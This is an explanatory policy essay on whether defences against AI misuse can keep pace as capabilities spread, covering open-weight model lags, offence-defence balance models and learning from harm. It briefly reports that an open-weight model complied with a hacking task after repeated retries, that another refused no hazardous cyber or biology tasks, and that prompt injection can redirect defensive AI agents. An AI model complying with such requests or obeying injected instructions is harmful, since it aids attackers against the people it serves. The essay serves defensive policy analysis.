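# Where defences can keep pace with widely available AI, and where they cannot

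## What does it mean for defences to keep pace with widely available AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can write software, answer scientific questions and exchange convincing messages with people. Those abilities are useful to nearly everyone, including people who want to break into computers, steal money, mislead voters or build weapons. Governments and companies can respond in two broad ways. Upstream limits change which capabilities developers build or who gets access to them. For example, a company may train its model to refuse certain requests, or may decide not to release it. Adaptation, or downstream defence, takes the capability and its spread as given and reduces the resulting harm with measures such as software repairs, checks on bank payments and vaccines.

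Limits on a capability become harder to maintain as it spreads from its first developer to many users, some of them unsupervised. Researchers call this spread diffusion, and its most visible form is the open-weight model. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine its responses. Most leading companies keep their weights private and offer the model only through a website or programming interface, where they can watch for misuse, close accounts and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

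Publishing a model's weights lets a hospital run the model on its own machines without sending patient data elsewhere, and it allows some safety research that needs access to the weights. But the developer permanently loses its controls over the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests models for dangerous capabilities, met very little resistance from the open-weight models in its July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* One of them, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a hacking task but complied after the testers tried again a few times.

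### Why a fixed capability becomes cheap

Publishing weights speeds up something that would happen anyway. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the underlying process with a simple model. An investment of i dollars buys an amount of computation f_h(i), which depends on hardware prices. A training algorithm, f_a, converts that computation into performance p, so that

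p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. The investment needed to reach a given level of performance falls, so more people can afford it (the access effect), and the performance that a given investment produces rises (the performance effect).

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Between 2006 and 2021, the computation that a dollar buys on AI chips doubled about every two years. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends halve the cost about every six and a half months, which roughly matches the prices that Pilz and colleagues report. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The evidence for language models is thinner. OpenAI's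 GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. This implies a similar rate, but the claim comes from a vendor.

Over the same years the most advanced models became far more expensive, because the leading companies kept raising their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, some twenty times as much as GPT-3. Spending has kept rising since. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

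Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability once its performance passes a certain threshold. A company with an enormous budget can train such a model first, followed by a mid-sized firm and eventually an individual. By that time the large company has moved well past the threshold, and this lead might allow defenders to work with better models than attackers have. Pilz and colleagues warn that the lead can vanish where performance hits a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget now gives little advantage there.

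Their basic model assumes that everyone trains their own system. With open weights, somebody else has already paid for the training, and the user pays only to run the model. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a think-tank paper in favour of open releases, notes that any company with servers can host such a model, so competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. In AISI's tests of simulated network attacks, a long run cost roughly $85 with either of two closed models from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model tested, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far in the attack.

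### From a model to a harm

Even when a dangerous model is cheap, more has to happen before it hurts anyone. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion, use, initial harm and impact. Its example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message tailored to a particular person. A developer builds a general-purpose model that writes well (development), and it becomes available to many people (diffusion). A criminal uses it to automate messages to the staff of an arms manufacturer (use). Someone falls for one, and the criminal gains access to sensitive files (initial harm). He sells them to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns to exploit its weaknesses, and people die as a result (impact).

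Upstream limits act on development and diffusion. The developer could make the model more likely to refuse such requests, release it in stages, or offer it only through an interface and cut off customers who break the rules. Adaptation acts on the rest of the chain, and Bernardi and colleagues sort it by the step it is meant to prevent.

Avoidance makes the harmful use more difficult or less attractive. The manufacturer could make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, so that the criminal does not know whom to write to. Credible punishment is also a form of avoidance, because the prospect of it deters some people from committing the crime. Controls on something the attacker has to obtain are another form, and they are strongest at a checkpoint, which is a step that an attacker cannot avoid and a defender can inspect, such as a payment or an order for synthetic DNA.

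Defenders assume that the phishing messages will be sent and try to make them fail. The company can train its staff to recognise them and install tools that flag suspect emails. It can also give very few people access to the most sensitive files, and require a colleague's approval for that access, so that an attacker gains much less from one careless click.

Remedy limits the harm once a thief has the files. The company could place false and misleading documents among the real ones, though it would have to do this before the break-in. Documents are also often of limited use without people who know what they leave out, so a government could reduce the incentives for such people to work for the foreign state.

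Bernardi and colleagues offer this scheme to help people think up measures, and do not claim that any particular measure works. They borrow the underlying distinction from climate policy, where mitigation reduces emissions and adaptation prepares for the warming that happens anyway. A society's resilience is its capacity to adapt to harm, withstand it and recover from it. Some resilience develops without planning, as when pedestrians learn to watch for cars, but speed limits and road safety campaigns had to be planned.

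### The adaptation buffer

Defenders need time to plan, so their ability to keep pace depends heavily on how long attackers must wait for a new capability. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy writer Toner calls this wait the adaptation buffer. It runs from the first demonstration of a capability to its wide availability, and during that time defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do.

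The idea rests on a distinction between frontier and fixed-capability policy targets. A frontier target covers whichever models are most advanced at the moment. Training them takes vast computing clusters, which are hard to hide, and this remains true as the frontier moves. A fixed-capability target covers a set level of ability, such as enough to help a novice hack the US power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. An attacker needs only a model that reaches that level, and such a model gets cheaper every year. Toner compares this to the amount of uranium needed for a bomb shrinking over time. Inspectors would begin with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. She concludes that indefinitely preventing the spread of such capabilities is the wrong goal, which advocates of nonproliferation dispute.

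Developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by keeping new models private for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting a capability earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, since OpenAI had described its own models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. She also acknowledged that the plan could fail if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would eliminate the remaining buffer, or if several new threats arrived at once.

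Whether a buffer is long enough depends on the defence. Suppose that open-weight models trail closed ones by five months and that a water company needs twelve months to replace a vulnerable control system. Each new attack capability is then widely available for seven months before the company is ready for it. If capabilities keep arriving on that schedule and the company gets no faster, it never catches up. To keep pace, defenders must either put their defences in place within the buffer or be able to tolerate what happens until they do.

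### How long is the buffer now?

Nobody measures the buffer directly, so the usual stand-in is the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. The length of that lag depends on the method used to measure it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Under a stricter criterion, which required the open model to score higher outright, the lag was six months. Epoch AI thinks its figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions and closed developers do not always release their best models.

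*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 benchmarks, supports the point about secret questions. It finds that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on private ones. This pattern would appear if developers trained, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. Some of the difference may instead come from outside providers hosting the open models incorrectly.

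*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent measurement. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag had been 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November. It grew because a lag measured this way increases by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

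All these figures measure how long ago closed models reached the level of today's open models. Defenders would rather know how long today's best closed models will stay ahead, which no benchmark can measure. Policy can also change how long that lead lasts. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an estimate in November 2026 that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could widen to nine months because of tighter chip rules and better protection against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another.

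To measure skill at cyber intrusion, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and had them attack simulated corporate networks. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. On the main network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI treats the network result as the weaker evidence because it had only a few networks to test on. The networks also had no active defenders, so neither result shows how a model would fare against a well-guarded company.

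Later in the year, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of 6-7 months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Lyptus Research, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, put the lag at 5.7 months. The same study found that the length of hacking task the best models can manage had also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so an attacker using open-weight models could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. Around half a year is a fair working estimate of the lag for cyber, but some attackers will not wait for open-weight models to catch up and may instead trick a closed model into helping or steal its weights.

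It would be a mistake to apply that figure to biology. AISI rules out drawing that inference from its results, and the lag varies even within hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin at building exploits. There is little evidence on the lag in biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a finding by the nonprofit SaferAI that GLM-5.2 was "only a few months" behind two leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the hazardous ones.

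Even a precisely measured lag in biology would mean something different from a lag in hacking. A hacking test comes close to the real act because the model's output is the attack, whereas a biology test measures advice, and someone still has to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory. Large general-purpose models also may not be the first to reach a dangerous biological capability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation of GPT-3. If a dangerous tool can take so little computation from the outset, there may be no buffer. Even where there is one, six months may be enough to repair a program but far too short to develop and manufacture a vaccine.

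### Substitutes and complements

Suppose that a society is deciding whether it still needs some upstream limit. Write H(L, A) for the expected harm over a given period when the limit L and the adaptation A are both in place, with 0 for the absence of either. Let h be the most expected harm that the society will accept. The adaptation substitutes for the limit if

H(0, A) ≤ h.

Defences keep pace if the harm stays acceptable with the limit gone. An adaptation can help without meeting this standard, because a measure that removes nine-tenths of an enormous expected harm may still leave far too much.

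The two are complements if each works better with the other:

H(L, 0) − H(L, A) > H(0, 0) − H(0, A).

The left side is the harm that the adaptation prevents when the limit is in force, and the right side is the harm it prevents without the limit. Rearranging the terms shows that the limit also prevents more harm when the adaptation is in place. For example, a six-month delay in releasing a model that is good at finding software flaws only postpones the attacks if nobody uses the time to make repairs. A six-month repair programme achieves little if the attacks begin on the first day. Together they might prevent most of the damage. Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation as a complement in the looser sense of something to pursue alongside limits, and do not claim that it could replace them.

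One measure can meet both conditions, so a society that could manage without a limit might still gain from keeping it. Whether it should keep the limit depends on the drawbacks. Removing virology from a model's knowledge might hinder a terrorist, but would also hinder students and scientists who fight disease. The value of h is also a political choice, and most countries already tolerate some fraud.

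Defences against cyber intrusion, fraud, disinformation, chemical weapons and biological weapons therefore keep pace if patching, detection, screening and recovery can hold H(0, A) at or below h while attackers' tools improve. Any assessment of whether they do applies only to a particular time. For example, a bank whose checks are sufficient against this year's open-weight models will, within a year or so, face criminals with the abilities that only the leading companies' models have today.

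## When does more capability help attackers, and when defenders?

As AI spreads, attackers and defenders often gain the same abilities. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the company that wrote the software and a thief who wants to break into it. Even if both sides double their efforts, one may gain an advantage, and which one can depend on how much each was investing before.

The main concept for studying whether capability favours attackers or defenders is the offence-defence balance, which political scientists developed to explain wars. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when a state can arm for protection without frightening its neighbours into arming too. He thought the danger was greatest when attacking was easier than defending, because every state then has more reason to fear the others and to strike before they do. Van Evera (1998), in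 *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, likewise argued that war is far more likely when conquest is easy. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, suggested that easy attacks might also discourage war, because they might make its outcome less predictable and so deter cautious leaders.

That dispute concerns the decisions of governments, but the measure that came out of it applies to any attacker. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, the balance is 3:1. The ratio is hard to measure in practice. Even in theory, it may change as both sides spend more, so the same attacker might need more or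 less than $6 million to overcome a defence that cost $2 million.

### How the balance changes as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a conflict with a contest success function, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect from investing A against a defender who invests D. The investments might be dollars, soldiers or hours spent looking for software flaws. Success might mean territory captured or flaws found.

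They derive two measures of the balance from this function. The ratio-for-success is

R(D) = D / min{A : F(A, D) = S*},

which is the defender's investment divided by the smallest investment that gives the attacker an expected success of S*. It is Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio turned upside down, so a higher value means an easier attack. Success-from-a-ratio instead fixes the ratio between the two investments and gives the attacker's expected success as both grow. If these measures rise with investment, growth favours attackers, and if they fall, it favours defenders. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, they first rise and then fall.

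Garfinkel and Dafoe found this pattern in a simple model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender does not know which ones the attacker will choose, and so spreads its force evenly. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than B times the defender's force there, because it is harder to advance than to fight from cover. No more than M units of force fit usefully at one point, so the attacker fills as many points as it can to that limit. If A is a whole multiple of M and no larger than NM, the force that breaks through is

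S = (A/M) × max{0, M − B × min(M, D/N)}.

In their example, there are ten points, B = 2 and M = 1. If each side has one unit of force, the defender can put only 0.1 units at each point. The attacker sends its whole unit to one point, loses 0.2 units and breaks through with 0.8. With two or three units on each side, 1.2 units break through, but with four, only 0.8 do. With five, the defender has half a unit at each point and nothing gets through.

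France's Maginot Line illustrates how a defender can gain when both sides spend more. The fortifications did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have fared better if both countries had been able to spend twice as much.

The model assumes that all points are alike, that no reinforcements arrive during the battle, and that each side's losses are proportional to the size of the opposing force. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that reasonable changes to these assumptions did not change the basic mechanism. An older military model with several dozen parameters produced the same pattern.

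Their second model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that the developers and users do not know about. A system has N flaws, and an attacker acquires a zero-day by finding one that the defender has missed. If one unit of effort yields one expected discovery, and neither side invests more than N units, the expected number of zero-days is

S = A × (N − D)/N.

Suppose there are ten flaws. If each side invests one unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. This rises to 2.5 when each invests five units, then falls to 0.9 at nine and to zero at ten. To expect one zero-day, the attacker needs two units of effort if the defender invests five, but ten if the defender invests nine.

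Attackers and defenders who search only a little will usually find different flaws by chance. Once both search a lot, the defender has already found most of the flaws the attacker finds, so those flaws are no longer zero-days. This assumes that defenders repair what they find, which many organisations do slowly or not at all.

The model rests on three further assumptions: each side's discoveries are independent of the other's, discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws are left, and no new flaws appear in the meantime. AI could undermine the first assumption in the defender's favour, because two sides using similar automated tools may find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker has found. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore considered the short-run effect of automation ambiguous.

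The assumption that no new flaws appear is more worrying, because AI also writes software. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites researcher Andrew Lohn's conclusion that AI will probably leave defenders with more products to protect and make those products more complex, though it may also help them design products with fewer flaws. Defenders reach the favourable end of the curve only if they find flaws faster than programmers add them.

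### A system with ten flaws

An expected number of zero-days can hide how often an attacker gets at least one, and one may be enough. The following calculation is the author's own illustration and does not describe a real system. Suppose again that a system has ten flaws. Each side finds each flaw independently with probability p, and an attack succeeds if the attacker holds at least one flaw that the defender missed. For any single flaw the chance of this is p(1 − p), so the chance that the attack succeeds is

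1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

This gives about 61% when p is 0.1, 94% at 0.5, 61% again at 0.9, and 9% at 0.99. If the attacker improves equally, a defender who finds nine flaws in ten is no safer than one who finds one in ten, and almost all of the benefit comes from finding the last few flaws.

A larger system needs a higher p to be equally safe. With 1,000 flaws and p = 0.99, an attack is nearly certain to succeed, and p must rise to about 0.9999 to bring the chance back to 9%. So even where defenders should in theory have the advantage eventually, better tools on both sides may first make them less safe for a long time.

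### Which conflicts follow this pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling, though other conditions may also produce it. They picture an attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker might get through.

- Full defensive coverage of a point stops nearly every attack there.
- A defender who invests enough can fully cover every point.
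- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a point that the defender covers much less well.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at any one of them.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. Suppose that a ship faces A missiles and fires D interceptors, divided evenly among them. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and a missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

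S = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

With two interceptors per missile, P = 0.5 and Q = 1, a quarter of the missiles get through. The ship takes an average of 2.5 hits from ten missiles and 25 from a hundred, so growth on both sides always helps the attacker. The defender could avoid this with a solid wall of interceptors, but they would get in each other's way and destroy one another. Defensive drones might do better, since they can hover, coordinate and deal with several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought it plausible but far from certain that growth in drone swarms would help attackers at first and defenders later.

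They left phishing and attacks with pathogens to future work, so their results do not show that defenders eventually gain the advantage in fraud or biology. Their conditions do suggest what to look for, such as whether, in biology, a complete protection exists against a given pathogen and whether a country could prepare one for every pathogen an attacker might choose.

### Discovery and repair over time

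In these models, each side invests once and the conflict then ends. Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. More recent models of cyberattacks include time, which makes the speed of repair important.

*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a situation in which the number of attackers targeting a flaw can grow until the flaw is patched. The expected total number of successful exploits stays finite only if attacker activity grows more slowly than both the discovery of flaws and their repair. A company that uses AI to find flaws quickly but still takes months to fix them would therefore gain little lasting protection. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the expected attack surface grows substantially if AI speeds up the appearance of flaws and the attacks on them fourfold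 while the defence stays the same.

Defenders may not have to find everything, however, if the attacker is willing to give up. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which the defender invests first and the attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. Let m be the rate at which the defender discovers flaws and μ the rate at which it repairs them. The attacker stops searching once

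mμ ≥ vr/c,

where v is the value to the attacker of time spent inside the system, r is the productivity of its search and c is the cost of searching. At a quarter of this threshold, the attacker still finds the flaw first half the time. It may even search harder at first as the defence improves, in order to remain competitive.

Cheap AI raises the threshold for deterrence by lowering the cost of searches. If that cost falls to a tenth, the defender must increase the product of its discovery and repair rates tenfold to deter the same attacker, for example by making each about 3.2 times as fast. The result also assumes that the attacker weighs costs against gains, which fits a criminal looking for profit better than a terrorist who values the damage above almost any cost.

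### When published knowledge helps defenders more

In the models so far, both sides already have the capability. But a developer deciding whether to publish a discovery needs to know who would gain from it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, break this down into what attackers and defenders could each do with the knowledge, and whether they would have obtained it anyway.

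Publishing a finding most helps attackers who have the skill to use it but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls into it depends on what is published. Code helps people who could not have written it from a description, and model weights help people who could not afford to train the model.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers sometimes argue that publishing does little harm because another group would soon publish the same thing, but Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every group could use it to excuse itself.

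For defenders, the value of a publication depends on whether it tells them something new, whether a solution exists and how easily that solution can be distributed. Software does well on all three counts. A program may contain many hidden flaws, so a report of one is valuable. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates carry it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so keeping quiet offers limited protection. These facts support the usual practice in computer security of warning the software maker first and telling the public later.

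A physical lock is much harder to patch. In 2003 a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which are useful, and that would have meant changing locks in buildings around the world. Locksmiths said the researcher, who came from computer security, was irresponsible.

Some dangers may have no adequate remedy to distribute. Decades of work on HIV have shown that some viruses are very difficult to vaccinate against. Knowing how to enrich uranium helps a country build a bomb but does not help its neighbour shelter people from one.

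Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to a debate over GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of this decision borrowed arguments from computer security. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that withholding the model was futile, and one pointed out that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month. Another team published Grover, a model designed to generate fake news, partly so that others could build defences against it.

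This comparison is flawed because AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. For instance, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. This worked because people recognise each other by voice, which no software update can change. Automated detection could help, but a phone company would have to monitor private calls and would sometimes flag real ones. Attackers can also adapt to a detector. When Grover's developers removed the fake articles that their detector caught, the detector had more trouble with the rest unless they trained it on many of those too.

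Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only security, so a publication that fails their test might still be worthwhile for its scientific or economic benefits. Their argument does not settle whether the case for disclosure in software still holds when the release is a model that can find thousands of flaws, because programmers who can fix any one flaw within weeks may be unable to fix them all in time.

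*Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) extends the question from a publication to an AI system and the society around it. It lists six factors that affect which side benefits: what the system can do, who has access to it, how easily users can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the political and regulatory setting. Most of these can help either side. For example, a propagandist could retrain an open-weight model to remove its filters, and a defender could retrain it to recognise a new disinformation campaign.

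The factors also affect one another. A model that users can easily alter is difficult to safeguard, and tight control over access can limit both attacks and defences, however capable the model is. Corsi and colleagues do not say how much each factor matters, so readers cannot use their taxonomy to determine which side gains in a particular case. They call for measurable indicators that might make this possible.

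The balance also depends on who can use new tools quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that there are no standard ways to assure the quality of AI security tools. That makes it difficult for defenders to adopt them in critical sectors, where a faulty tool could itself do damage, while attackers don't face this constraint.

### Can defenders rely on having better models?

The most advanced developers might compensate for these disadvantages by giving defenders better models than attackers have. Pilz and colleagues suggest that such models could find software flaws before attackers with weaker models exploit them. In the ten-flaw illustration, suppose the attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.5 and the defender finds it with probability 0.9. The chance of a successful attack is then about 40%, compared with 94% if both probabilities were 0.5. The defender would need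 a probability of 0.99 to reduce it to about 5%. A clear lead therefore makes a successful attack much less likely but does not rule it out, because the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed.

In other domains, even a large lead may not help defenders much, because attack and defence are different tasks. For example, Pilz and colleagues write that even a very capable model for predicting protein behaviour might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent developed with a somewhat weaker model. They warn that biotechnology may favour attackers so heavily that the spread of dangerous models in that field would pose an unacceptable risk.

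A lead can also disappear when models reach a performance ceiling, as the example of handwritten digits showed. The ceiling can be technical, because a model has already extracted everything relevant from its data, or practical, because further improvement is possible but no longer useful. For example, a program that only needs to recognise a fixed set of voice commands gains nothing from understanding rare words.

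Once everyone has caught up, the outcome depends on the underlying balance between attack and defence and on how capable either side can become. In the ten-flaw illustration, attacks succeed 61% of the time if neither side's chance of finding each flaw can exceed 0.9, but 9% of the time if the limit is 0.99. Pilz and colleagues point out that rich defenders could still retain one advantage, since they can afford to run more copies of a model or run them faster.

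Defensive AI also gives attackers a new target. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) accepts that AI may restore the balance in the long run, but warns that attackers can use prompt injection, hiding instructions in the material that a defensive system reads. It also cites research on attackers who add flaws to software by disguising them as repairs. Such attacks cost about a thousandth as much as defending against them, and automated defences detected only around 62% of the attacks.

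Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, builds this problem into a model of an arms race. The probability of a breach at one point of entry is

q = q₀h(a) / [q₀h(a) + (1 − q₀)(1 + δ(a)ds)].

Here q₀ is the probability without AI on either side, and a and d are the amounts of AI that the attacker and defender use. The function h(a) is the extra strength of AI-assisted attacks. The effectiveness of the defender's AI is δ(a), which falls as the attacker uses more AI, and s is the information available to the defence. Attackers can reduce δ by learning to evade a detector or by flooding the system that sorts alerts.

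Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding without AI, and defensive AI lowers this to 20%. If the attacker's AI then doubles the strength of the attack, the chance rises to 33%. If it also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the chance rises to 44%. Attackers gain more from undermining a defender's AI when the defender relies on it more.

Defenders can use AI to attack their own systems first. Bono argues that this reduces the problem but cannot remove it, because attackers can adapt immediately. A defender must turn each discovery into a change that is safe, works with other software and does not interrupt service.

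He puts more hope in sharing information between points of entry, such as email accounts and laptops. Let R₀ be the effect of a little more offensive AI relative to a little more defensive AI, before either side has any. If the defender has a fixed capacity for processing warnings and divides it among N points of entry, then

R₀ = αN / (δ₀s[1 + γ(N − 1)]),

where α is the initial strength of offensive AI and δ₀ that of defensive AI. The parameter γ measures how far warnings from one point help with detection at another. With ten points and no sharing (γ = 0), R₀ is ten times as high as with a single point. At γ = 0.5 it is only about 1.8 times as high, and with full sharing the number of points no longer matters.

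Bono's model treats sharing as free and all points of entry as alike, and he does not test it against data. When attackers break into a supplier and reach its customers automatically, sharing cannot stop the initial compromise and only helps detect what the attackers do next. Bono also argues that companies will tend to share too little and spend too much on private defences that send attackers elsewhere, because a company that shares its warnings improves detection for everyone but receives only part of the benefit. He bases this argument on general economics, not on his model.

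## When can society learn from harm as it happens, and when is the first failure too late?

Societies have often learned to protect themselves only after something went wrong. In the 1870s American farmers began using arsenic and other inorganic pesticides, and beekeepers soon noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a fruit tree and its bees in netting, sprayed the tree as usual and found that most of the bees died. By the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming. Orchardists quickly complied because they needed the bees to pollinate their crops.

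*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States dealt with five technological risks, recounts this episode. The episode shows all the steps of adaptation by feedback: harm occurs, people notice it and trace it to a cause, and someone who can fix the cause has a reason to do so. Nobody has to foresee the danger. Banks improve their security checks in much the same way, by finding out how thieves took customers' money.

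Morone and Woodhouse say this kind of trial and error works well only if the effects of a mistake are mild enough to bear and if understandable evidence of the mistake arrives fairly soon.

### How feedback breaks down

Evidence of harm can take decades to build up, while the benefits may be obvious. Persuasive evidence against the insecticide DDT took about 25 years, and evidence against lead and asbestos took longer. Farmers who sprayed arsenic saw better harvests at once, but by the 1920s the soil in some orchards contained more than forty times the natural level of arsenic, and young trees struggled to survive. Slow evidence is a particular problem with AI, because attackers may have moved on to a new model by the time anyone understands what they did with the old one.

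Some harm stays hidden because attackers conceal it. An intruder who copies a company's files leaves the originals in place, so the company may never notice. Public records of harm are also selective. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the AI Incident Database takes its cases from news reports, so it reflects what journalists choose to cover. Researchers know very little about how attackers use AI.

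Even when people notice a harm, they may not know its cause. If a bank's customers suddenly lose more money to fraud, the criminals may have better models, there may be more criminals, or someone may have leaked a list of telephone numbers. Each cause needs a different remedy. But a mistaken explanation can still be useful. In 1925 newspapers wrongly attributed an epidemic in New Jersey and Philadelphia to pesticide residues on fruit, but federal inspectors then found apples with very high residues.

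Finally, the people who could fix the problem may have no reason to. Boston's health department began seizing apples and pears contaminated with arsenic in 1919, and federal officials spent about a decade trying to educate growers, with little success. In 1925 and 1926, British newspapers took up the story and the British government threatened to ban American produce. American shippers then limited the arsenic on fruit for export. Fruit sold in the United States improved more gradually, and the farm lobby helped keep the permitted residues there above the British limit.

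Insurance and lawsuits can give companies a reason to prevent harm. An insurer that pays for break-ins can charge careless companies more, and a court can make a manufacturer compensate its victims. Without either, a company saves nothing by preventing losses that fall on strangers. Lawsuits work less well when nobody can prove what caused the harm or when the loss is enormous. A company with $1 billion in assets cannot pay for a $100 billion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to care about the other $99 billion.

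### Two risks with the same expected loss

Suppose that AI-assisted fraud causes a thousand incidents a year, each costing $1 million. The loss in the first year is $1 billion. Banks learn from these cases, and the number of incidents falls by 20% a year. The total cost, however long the fraud continues, is

$1 billion × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = $1 billion / (1 − 0.8) = $5 billion.

Now suppose that there is also a 1% chance each year of an event that costs $100 billion. The expected loss in the first year is again $1 billion. But there are no small incidents to learn from, so the risk stays at 1%. The chance that the event happens at least once within 30 years is

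1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

The expected loss over those 30 years is $30 billion, six times the total cost of the fraud. Yet there is a 74% chance that nothing happens and the preparations look like a waste of money.

The banks can also find out quickly whether their defences work. If incidents are independent, chance alone will usually change a yearly total of 1,000 by only a few dozen, so a fall to 800 is good evidence that something has improved.

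There is no such test for the rare event. Suppose experts disagree about whether its yearly probability is 1% or 2%. Ten years without the event are 90% likely if the risk is 1% and 82% likely if it is 2%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally plausible should be only 53% confident in the lower one after those ten years. Reaching 95% confidence would take about 290 years without the event. A government that halves the risk therefore cannot prove it from the record, and may look no more competent than one that lets the risk double.

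The $100 billion event is a one-shot harm, meaning one so rare and large that society cannot learn from repeated smaller cases before the first large one. An equally large harm would not be one-shot if smaller events of the same kind always came first, because defenders could learn from those.

### Why the average of past losses misleads

Many kinds of loss lie between these two examples. Larger losses are rarer than small ones, but their frequency falls so gradually with size that a few enormous losses make up much of the total. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so adding the tallest person in the world to a group of a thousand barely changes the group's average.

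An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that every incident costs at least $1 million, and that the probability of a loss above x million dollars is

P(X > x) = (1/x)^1.1.

Half of all losses are below $1.9 million, but the true average is $11 million. About one incident in 2,000 costs more than $1 billion, yet these incidents account for half of the expected total.

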